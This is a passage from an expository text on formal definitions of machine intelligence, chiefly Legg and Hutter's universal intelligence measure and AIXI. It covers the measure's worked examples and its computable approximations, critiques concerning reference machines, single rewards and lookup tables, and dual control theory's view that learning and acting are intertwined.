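The total reward needs a limit, or it might be infinite. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, but the choice of discount affects which agents score best. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. A discount factor of 0.95 makes an agent look about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon, some task needs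 a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore use no discount and include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, so some reward quick success and others reward patience.

The class $E$ contains every computable environment that meets this condition. Without the restriction to computable environments, some would have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them on a computer, and most would have little structure to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance, because the definition only requires that a program can compute the probabilities of events such as coin flips, not predict their outcomes.

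The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the same as in Solomonoff induction, so it also depends on the reference machine. The weights must be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would have an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor as part of intelligence. For example, when an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

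An environment can be very complex without being difficult. If it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, an agent that understands nothing about it still earns that maximum. But $E$ also contains environments that behave in the same way and reward different things, so knowledge that is useless for one goal can still raise an agent's score by helping it reach another.

### Scoring policies in the Two Coins Game

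Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins, for a reward of $1. The number of heads is the observation. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice this from the results.

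To keep the total reward within the limit, suppose the game lasts two rounds and a correct guess earns 1/2. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has an expected total of 1/2, and always guessing 2 has an expected total of 1/4. Now add two environments with trick coins, one in which both coins always land heads and one in which both always land tails. Suppose each of these takes 2 bits to describe and the fair game takes 3, which gives weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. (As before, the lengths are made up.)

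| Policy | Always heads (weight 1/4) | Always tails (weight 1/4) | Fair coins (weight 1/8) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.06 |
| Guess at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.21 |
| Always guess 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.28 |
| Guess 2, then repeat the last result | 1 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 0.41 |

The last policy learns from its observations. With the two-tailed coins, it loses the first round but wins the second. With fair coins, it earns less than the policy that always guesses 1, but it has the highest score overall because it does reasonably well with every kind of coin.

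No other policy can score more than 0.41 in this class. Before the first toss, the weights make two heads and two tails equally likely and one head much less likely, so 2 is as good a guess as any. After any result, the best guess is that it will repeat. AIXI would make the same calculation if it considered only these three environments.

The same reasoning applies to the full class. An average of expected rewards across environments is the expected reward in the averaged environment, so

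$$\sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu = V^\pi_\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the universal mixture over the class. The left side is the policy's universal intelligence, and AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises the right side. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score, although a specialist can beat it in a particular environment. This is no independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

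### How the measure ranks simple agents

The measure is more informative about weaker agents. Legg and Hutter rank random agents lowest, except for agents that actively try to do badly. This ranking describes typical behaviour across the full class, but in the small class above, always guessing 1 did even worse than acting at random. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it plays one complex game extremely well and can do nothing else.

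A very simple learner called "basic" ranks above both. It records the average reward that followed each action after each observation, then picks the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It cannot do well in an environment that rewards it for choosing a different action from last time, because it doesn't remember its last action. An agent called "2back", which keeps statistics on the last two steps, can learn to alternate and so ranks higher.

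Both agents fail on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at each step. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next step earns 16 times what resting would earn then. The rewards halve with each step, so climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting twice. The "2forward" agent looks two steps ahead and climbs, so it ranks above 2back.

The first improvement gives the agent better predictions, and the second gives it better planning. Both raise its score, but we couldn't tell from the score alone which part had improved. Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking informally and say that more complex agents are usually hard to compare. They don't know where humans would rank, but they suggest that some learning algorithms might not rank far below us, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses.

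### A version that a computer can run

$\Upsilon$ is uncomputable, so Legg and Veness (2011) estimate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by testing agents in randomly generated environments. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness write the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they add an instruction that produces a random symbol. A generator picks symbols at random until it reaches the end of a program. Long programs are less likely, so the sampling favours simple environments, and a plain average of the agent's rewards replaces the weighted sum. At each step, the program reads the agent's recent actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discard programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond and programs that never read or write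 anything. They also run each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

Trials have a fixed length and no discount, because discounting would give the least weight to the later steps, by which time the agent has learned the most. With 100,000 steps per trial, the six agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which scored 0.
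2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action without predicting percepts.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate as well.
6. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and sampling possible futures.

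Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials every learner scored lower and MC-AIXI lost first place, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Its first place in the long trials is less impressive because the test approximates a measure that AIXI maximises by definition. Legg and Veness say that such a test can only show that the measure behaves as expected. They tried only one reference machine, but small changes to it made little difference to the results.

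They also varied MC-AIXI's search effort and the size of its world model separately, in trials of 50,000 steps. More search effort, which improves planning, consistently raised the agent's score, even without a larger model. The gains from a larger model appeared to stop at about eight symbols of context, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

Schaul and colleagues propose a different practical version, which uses games and limits computing time. Each test has a learning phase and an evaluation phase, and rewards count only in the second. The agent decides when to switch. Schaul and colleagues worry that an agent that lost points for every mistake might act too carefully and learn too little, so the learning phase lets it experiment freely. The test still measures what the agent has learned by the rewards it earns afterwards.

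### The claim that reward is enough

Legg and Hutter define intelligence by reward but make no claim about where an agent's abilities come from. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that perception, knowledge, language, social intelligence and other abilities can all arise from maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment.

Their example is a squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger. To do this, it must recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each of these abilities. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) quotes their extension of this argument to general intelligence, in which an animal must be able to forage, fight and flee to maximise one overall reward. The argument replaces Legg and Hutter's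 "wide range of environments" with one environment varied enough to demand a wide range of abilities.

Silver and colleagues mean that the abilities would emerge from pursuing almost any practical goal. The claim would be trivial if designers could choose a special reward for each ability, such as points for naming objects correctly. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero acquired all of these skills by learning to win. However, Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment, and their claim about richer ones remains a conjecture. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes it.

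Silver and colleagues also explain why an agent's knowledge might depend on its goal. They define knowledge as information inside the agent, and argue that a rich environment contains far more potential knowledge than any agent can store. An early human in the Arctic needed to know about polar bears and ice, while one in Africa needed to know about lions and savannah. But they expect a squirrel that minimised pain or maximised offspring to develop much the same perception and movement as one that minimised hunger. If they are right, an agent needs some goal to become intelligent, but many of its abilities don't depend on which goal it has.

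### Why the definition allows a two-part agent

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent only by its policy, which specifies what the agent does but not how it decides. They say outright that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. An agent with a separate predictor and planner would score the same as a giant table listing the same actions for the same histories. The measure therefore cannot lower an agent's score for being built from two parts, and AIXI, the agent with the highest score, is defined in two parts.

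Legg and Hutter also consider prediction on its own. They pair Solomonoff induction with the C-Test, an intelligence test in which people or machines continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. For environments that respond to actions, they pair AIXI with universal intelligence. They consider the C-Test too limited because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They therefore disagree with a defender of pure prediction about how much of intelligence prediction covers, but not about whether an agent can have a separate predictor.

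The same combination appears in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Legg, Hutter and others. The paper uses the Legg–Hutter score to put artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and AIXI on one scale. AGI roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which real systems can only approach.

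The paper doesn't use the score literally, and nobody has calculated it for a current AI system. The paper also warns against comparing AIXI with a finished language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. A fair comparison is between AIXI and the method that trained the model, or between the model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised system might do better than AIXI on a given set of benchmarks. As the range of tasks widens, AIXI must eventually outperform it, although real systems may improve unevenly along the way.

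*From AGI to ASI* describes training a large model to predict internet text as a limited approximation of AIXI's universal predictor. AIXI's design would then suggest building an agent by adding explicit planning and decision-making to this model. According to the paper, it is still an open question how closely today's AI agents follow this design, and how far models trained with rewards learn to make decisions without a separate planner.

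## Objections to defining intelligence by reward

Legg and Hutter started from the idea that intelligence is success in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a formula, they expressed success as a single number, gave simple environments more weight, and looked only at an agent's policy. Critics have attacked each of these choices, and some also reject the underlying idea.

### A perfect predictor can score zero

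A system that predicts everything perfectly but ignores rewards would still score above 0 under the original definition, because rewards are never negative and some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) removes this element of luck by also allowing punishments, so that rewards range from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image that gives the same observations but reverses the sign of each reward.

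A reference machine is called symmetric if every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. A machine can be made symmetric by starting every program with a keyword, POS or NEG, which determines whether the machine reverses the rewards.

For example, suppose an agent pulls one of two levers, twice. In one environment, each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 1/2 and each pull of the right lever gives −1/2. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The two environments have equal weight, so we can add the scores.

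| Agent | Original | Mirror image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Starts left, repeats after a reward, switches after a punishment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Starts left, switches after a reward, repeats after a punishment | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last agent is the "dual" of the one above it, since it treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. Alexander and Hutter prove that on a symmetric machine, the dual $\bar\pi$ of any agent $\pi$ has the opposite score:

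$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual. Its score must therefore equal minus itself, which is only possible if it is 0.

This result depends on what an agent does, regardless of what it knows. A system could predict every percept, including rewards, and still score 0 if the rewards never affected its actions. A machine that always presses the same button also scores 0. Announcing its predictions to a tester that rewards correct ones wouldn't help the system, because the mirror-image tester would punish them. To score above 0, the system would have to adjust its answers to get more reward, even when that meant giving false ones. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want to prevent Scientist AI from adjusting its answers this way, so a fully successful version of their predictor would score 0 by design.

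A defender of the measure can reply that 0 is the right score for a system that achieves nothing. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, says of a related definition that a machine's knowledge counts only as far as it helps the machine extract rewards. If we add expectimax to the perfect predictor, the same knowledge earns a high score. The 0 therefore shows that the predictor lacks a planner and does not measure how much it knows. But Legg and Hutter's claim that intelligence without a goal would be unobservable looks too strong, since anyone could check a predictor's knowledge by reading its predictions.

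The negative scores raise a different problem, because an agent that reliably finds the worst outcome may be just as capable as one that finds the best. Similarly, someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows all the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider ignoring the minus sign. They regard both versions as valid. In their view, the signed score measures performance, while the unsigned score measures the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. The unsigned score fits better with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The perfect predictor still scores 0 in both versions.

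### The ranking depends on the reference machine

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of agents completely. Take AIXI with some universal mixture $\xi$, and suppose its first action is to pull the left lever. Now define an environment $\nu$ in which pulling left first brings a reward of 0 forever, and pulling right first brings the maximum reward forever. Although AIXI is uncomputable, $\nu$ is a simple program, because it only needs to contain AIXI's first action. We then score agents with a new mixture:

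$$\xi' = 0.99\,\nu + 0.01\,\xi.$$

This still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as much a universal mixture as $\xi$ was. Leike and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1, so AIXI's score is

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times V^{\mathrm{AIXI}}_{\xi} \le 0.01.$$

A policy that pulls right first scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. No policy gets an intermediate score, so the test effectively measures only whether a policy pulls right first, which AIXI does not do.

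This is Corollary 14 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In general, for any AIXI and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some universal mixture gives that AIXI a score of at most $\varepsilon$ while the highest score is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and changes AIXI's prior instead. With a badly chosen prior, AIXI scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score. According to Corollary 15, any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible score under some universal mixture. Corollaries 13 and 15 rest on the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen policy.

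The same change of weights would hardly affect a predictor. Dividing the true hypothesis's weight by 100 adds only $\ln 100$, about 4.6, to the bound on the predictor's total error over an infinite future. The theory of knowing is much more robust to a poor prior than the theory of acting, because a predictor can learn from its mistakes, while an agent may be unable to undo its first action.

The obvious remedy is to allow only "natural" reference machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity, and expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Another proposal requires that the chosen machine and some standard machine can run each other's programs with little extra code. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Their calculations also suggest that the requirement is weak.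 With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a machine with a dogmatic prior needs only seven extra bits to run an ordinary program. The number of extra bits the standard machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs depends partly on the complexity of the favoured policy, which is very low for a policy like "do nothing".

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to define naturalness without choosing a standard machine. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and write down the results. On a natural machine, the chance that a random program prints this string is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But we can build another universal machine that prints the string when its program is "0" and runs the rest of the program on the natural machine when the first bit is 1. On this machine, the chance is more than 1/2. The odd machine needs one extra bit to imitate the natural one, while the natural one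 needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one. Müller therefore proposed that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate.

To turn this into a number, he feeds random bits to a universal machine. Each bit can make it treat the remaining input as a different machine would, which produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would be natural weights for the machines. Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all computers. There are chains of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can follow such a chain forever and never return.

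The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but Müller argues that any attempt to remove the dependence completely must fail, because we can always rename the output strings, which turns any proposed set of weights into another that is equally good.

The symmetry between rewards and punishments is a more modest requirement. Alexander and Hutter propose it as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what properties a good reference machine should have. It offsets the trap in the example above, because an agent that pulls left first gets 0 in both $\nu$ and its mirror image, while the rewards and punishments for pulling right cancel. But it doesn't offset traps that come later. Suppose AIXI repeats an action after a reward and switches after a punishment. An environment could start with a small reward and then heavily punish repetition. Its mirror image would start with a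 small punishment and then heavily punish switching, so AIXI would lose in both.

We could also accept the dependence on the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that it may reflect many kinds of intelligence, and that a machine on which chess is easy to program would give a measure of chess intelligence. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This position is reasonable, but it means we can't call AIXI the most intelligent agent without saying which machine we are using.

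### Simple environments dominate the score

Even if we agreed on a reference machine, the score would depend mainly on simple environments. Alexander writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. The figure of 100 is illustrative, but any reference machine has some such threshold. Because the weights have a finite sum, a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of the total weight, leaving little for the infinitely many others.

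Alexander proposes comparing agents by an election instead. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, whatever the margin, just as a chess rating depends on who won and not on how easily. Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any method of combining votes that meets a few basic conditions of fairness when the number of voters is finite. Some methods do meet those conditions when there are infinitely many voters, and they are based on mathematical objects called free ultrafilters. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win, and no finite set is, so a handful of simple environments can't decide the result.

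Ranking agents with a free ultrafilter removes the bias but makes the measure unusable, since mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can give an explicit example of one. The method also replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. They find "simplicity" too vague, and know of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Scientists find both simplicity and complexity in nature, they argue, as when elementary particles make up galaxies and molecules make up mammals. They accept that simplicity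 can matter for other reasons, such as reducing computation.

Some of the critics' objections concern scientists who choose one hypothesis and ignore the rest, which the universal mixture doesn't do. But the critics are right that the mixture's weights need a defence. Legg and Hutter defend them by arguing that an intelligence test should reward good guesses on average, even when a good guess turns out badly. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" He gives the player the note for a yes and keeps it for a no, then moves to the next note. By the 13th note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter don't want to count this as intelligence. A game with a hidden exception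 takes longer to describe than one without, so it gets less weight, and following the pattern earns more reward on average.

To rank agents, we need weights on environments or some other rule for choosing among policies. Dominitz and Manski recommend first eliminating every dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative is never worse and is sometimes better. This step eliminates no policies when we consider all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved this by showing that for any policy and any rival that does better somewhere, we can construct an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival. Dominitz and Manski say that there is no single best way to choose among undominated options.

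### Skill can come from practice or built-in knowledge

A chess program might play well because it learns quickly, because it has played millions of games, or because its designers gave it the right moves. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can produce it. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. On this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

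Legg and Hutter's measure partly meets this objection. It counts the rewards an agent receives while learning, so a slow learner scores lower in environments that give rewards early. But the measure doesn't correct for built-in knowledge. An agent that starts with the answers to the most heavily weighted environments can outscore one that has to learn them. Chollet would compare systems with similar starting knowledge, and he thinks general AI should start with human-like knowledge so that we can compare it with human intelligence. Requiring human-like knowledge gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure that makes no special reference to humans.

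*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence. One speaker doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

Some definitions also require an intelligent system to make good use of limited time and memory. Legg and Hutter think this requirement is either superfluous, because every real system has limits, or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

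### Tests of prediction and compression

We could also stop using rewards and test prediction directly, which would give the perfect predictor full marks. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, did this in the C-Test, the series-completion test that Legg and Hutter found too limited. It gives each problem a formal level of complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, because it combines two patterns: a, z, y, x and a, c, e. (The next letter is g.)

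The C-Test counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the complexity computable. Each problem has one explanation that is much simpler than the others, so the right answer is less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. The C-Test therefore avoids part of the problem that Leike and Hutter found.

Compression also tests prediction. If a predictor gives the next symbol probability $p$, storing that symbol takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A letter takes 1 bit if its predicted probability was 1/2, and about 0.08 bits if it was 17/18. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. In 2006, Hutter launched a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, and in 2020 he increased the sample to 1 gigabyte. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so contestants gain nothing by hiding a copy of the text inside it. This rule treats built-in knowledge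 more strictly than the Legg–Hutter measure does.

Legg and Hutter doubt that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general intelligence. They point out that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world, but little that would help to compress an encyclopaedia. Hernández-Orallo himself later worked on interactive tests. In 2010, he and David Dowe proposed one in which agents act and receive rewards, with environments balanced so that random behaviour earns zero reward on average.

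Tests of prediction also face the question of how to score deliberate failure. Alexander and Hutter note that a system that predicts wrongly on purpose scores lower than one that guesses blindly, even though it may need to know the right answers to avoid them.

### One number may not capture every goal

In a reply to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues questioned whether the reward can be a single number. Animals have several needs, such as food, water and safety, and a single signal doesn't show which of them an action affected. An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can learn how its actions affect each one and adapt quickly when its priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues also consider a single reward unsafe, because an agent might sacrifice something that people value for a gain elsewhere.

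Silver and colleagues argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. It is well known, however, that weighted sums cannot represent every preference among objectives. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies. Policy A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, B scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and C scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, C's weighted score is always 4, while either A or B always scores at least 5. No choice of weights makes C the best policy, although someone who wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible would choose it.

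Weighted sums are therefore too limited, but a single reward can still rank C first. The environment can record both scores and give the smaller one as the reward at the end, so that C receives 4 and the others receive 0.

Suppose instead that we want to maximise the smaller of the two *average* scores over many deliveries. Flipping a coin between A and B gives an average of 5 for both speed and safety, so it is better than always choosing A or always choosing B. No reward can express this preference, because the expected reward from the coin flip is halfway between the rewards for A and B, so it can't be higher than both.

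Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. The hypothesis, due to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and require the following:

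- Completeness and transitivity: the preferences rank any two options, without going round in circles.
- Continuity: no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every possible gain.
- Independence: if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when both carry the same chance of being replaced by a third.
- Temporal indifference: what happens first may scale the difference in value between two continuations but may not reverse it.

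The first three are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. They guarantee a utility $u$ for each history, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. The last condition breaks the utility down into rewards. If $t$ is the first step and $h$ is the rest of the history, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the first step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor, which may depend on that step.

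The coin flip violates independence. An engineer who would accept no increase in the risk of a fatal accident, however large the gain in output, violates continuity. A diner who wants fish after soup but soup after fish violates temporal indifference. Legg and Hutter can accommodate this last kind of goal because rewards in their environments can depend on the whole history, so the reward for the second course can depend on what the first one was.

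The other violations do restrict the measure, since it can't test agents on goals that break the conditions for expected utility. Many decision theorists would reply that such goals are irrational, but people often have priorities they refuse to trade off. The measure may still be useful, though, because rewards can express a very wide range of goals, even if not all of them.

### A lookup table could earn a high score

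In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging typed messages. Block argued that such a machine would have no real intelligence, and therefore that good behaviour can't be enough to make something intelligent.

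A table could also do well on Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter show that, if later rewards count for less, a machine that looks up an agent's first $k$ actions in a table and then repeats one action forever can come as close as we like to the agent's score. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rewards after step 90 make up less than 1% of the total weight, so a table covering 90 steps would come within 0.01 of AIXI's score.

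The table would need an entry for every sequence of percepts. Even with two possible percepts at each step, that is about $10^{27}$ entries. AIXI is uncomputable, so we have no general method for filling them in, but the finished table would be finite and an ordinary program could consult it.

The table is so large because it has to cover many different environments. Alexander points out that in any single deterministic environment, an agent can match another agent's score by repeating that agent's actions in order, ignoring all observations and rewards. A table for many environments has to specify a response to each possible history, so the machine appears to learn when viewed from the outside.

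Legg and Hutter reply to Block that an agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous lookup table. They give a similar answer to John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Their measure takes understanding into account if it improves an agent's performance, and they see no practical reason to measure it otherwise.

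This answer is consistent, and it is a good one for someone who wants to know what a machine can do. But Block could agree that the table would be useful and still deny that it is intelligent. Chollet's definition supports him, since the table has all its skill from the start and never acquires any. Dowe and Alan Hájek suggested that a test should also require the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude a plain lookup table. A tester would then have to examine the machine's workings as well as its behaviour.

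### Which objections apply to any definition by success

The objections to the reference machine and the weights concern Legg and Hutter's particular formula. If we defined intelligence as success on a fixed list of tasks, we wouldn't need either, although we would have to defend the list. The objection to a single reward also doesn't refute the broad idea of measuring intelligence by success, because an agent can succeed at a goal that no reward can express. Chollet still measures success at tasks, but adjusts it for the knowledge and practice it required.

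The lookup table achieves a great deal in the world and the perfect predictor achieves nothing, so a definition of intelligence based only on achieving goals has to rank the table higher, whatever weights it uses. This ranks an agent that knows a great deal below one that does not appear to understand anything. Anyone who thinks this ranking is wrong needs a definition that also depends on what happens inside the agent.

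## The view that learning and acting are one process

AIXI's formula suggests looking inside an agent for a predictor and a planner, much as Savage's suggests looking for beliefs and preferences. A rival view holds that this division misdescribes any agent that must act to learn about its world, because learning and acting are then a single process. The view draws on control engineering, on a theory of behaviour called active inference, and on studies of agents that are part of the world they model.

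### Actions that both steer and inform

The navigator in the ship problem knew exactly how the ship would respond to each correction, and so could estimate and steer separately. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced dual control for controllers that lack such knowledge. Each of their actions both steers the system and reveals how it works. Feldbaum (1961), in *Dual control theory. IV*, derived a general algorithm for the best strategy. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) links the double role of actions to what researchers now call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

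Suppose an agent chooses between two options at each step. The first always gives a reward of 0.6. The second either always gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0. The agent has not tried the second option yet, but trying it once would reveal which reward it gives.

With two steps left, trying the new option first is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.16, because the agent stays with the new option if it gives a reward and goes back to the known one if it doesn't. Taking the known option twice is worth 1.2, so the agent should not experiment. With three steps left, trying the new option first is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (0 + 1.2) = 1.92, more than the 1.8 from taking the known option three times.

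| Steps left | Always take the known option | Try the new option, then respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.24 |

The agent has the same beliefs in every row, but it finds out about the new option only if it has at least three steps left.

An agent that plans with its average estimate treats the new option as if it gave a reward of 0.4 for certain, so it takes the known option every time, even with a million steps left. Its estimate of the new option never changes, because the rewards of 0.6 it receives contain no information about that option. If the new option is in fact the good one, the agent loses 0.4 on every remaining step. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. It was optimal for the ship, but here it prevents the agent from ever learning whether the new option is better.

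The agent can expect 1.92 because it can change its later choices after a disappointing first try. An agent that fixed all three choices in advance could expect at most 1.8. AIXI's planner therefore has to simulate its own future learning, as it did with the two levers.

Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, used this difference to classify controllers. Some learn only from whatever data their past actions happened to produce. Others take into account what they will be able to observe later and plan their learning to suit the goal. Tse warned that too much probing usually worsens control performance.

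We can see both mistakes by giving the ship a rudder of unknown strength $b$. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a system of this kind:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t + w_t.$$

As before, the current $w_t$ has variance 1 and the penalty is $x_{t+1}^2 + 2u_t^2$, but the gauge is now perfect. The navigator's estimate of $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Looking one step ahead, a navigator who plans with the average estimate would choose the first correction below, and one who allows for the uncertainty would choose the second:

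$$u = -\frac{\mu x}{2+\mu^2}, \qquad u = -\frac{\mu x}{2+\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the ship is 6 metres off the line, $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 3$. The first navigator applies a correction of −2 and the second, more cautious one applies −1. The new position then tells them something about the rudder, and the variance of their estimate falls to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2u^2}.$$

This is about 0.23 for the first navigator and 0.75 for the second. The bold navigator learns more, but only by accident, since the first formula doesn't account for learning. The cautious navigator can get stuck. If the variance were 597, the correction would be only −0.01, and the variance would still be about 563 afterwards. A navigator who is very unsure of the rudder hardly uses it, and so remains unsure. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

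Klenske and Hennig point out that the cautious rule is optimal when only one step remains. Deliberate probing needs at least two steps, because the information it produces can only help a later decision. Even with two steps, they could not write down a formula for the best first correction and had to estimate it by random sampling.

The best time to learn can also depend on the state of the system. In a simulation in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), an unstable system starts in a region where exploration isn't worthwhile. The controller does nothing for three steps and learns nothing about the unknown parameter. It then randomises its action for one step and quickly learns the parameter's value.

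A defender of the split can accept all of these results and reply that the planner should treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state of the world. In the example of the two options, the three states are that the new option is untested, known to pay, or known not to pay. Trying it moves the agent from the first state to the second with probability 0.4 and to the third with probability 0.6. This is an ordinary planning problem with known rules. Tse calls this kind of summary of the past an information state, and Klenske and Hennig do something similar by adding the unknown parameters to the physical state.

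Two agents with different planning horizons would draw the same conclusions from the same data, and they learn different things only because they collect different data. On this reply, knowing and acting can therefore be defined separately, but what an agent learns still depends on how it acts.

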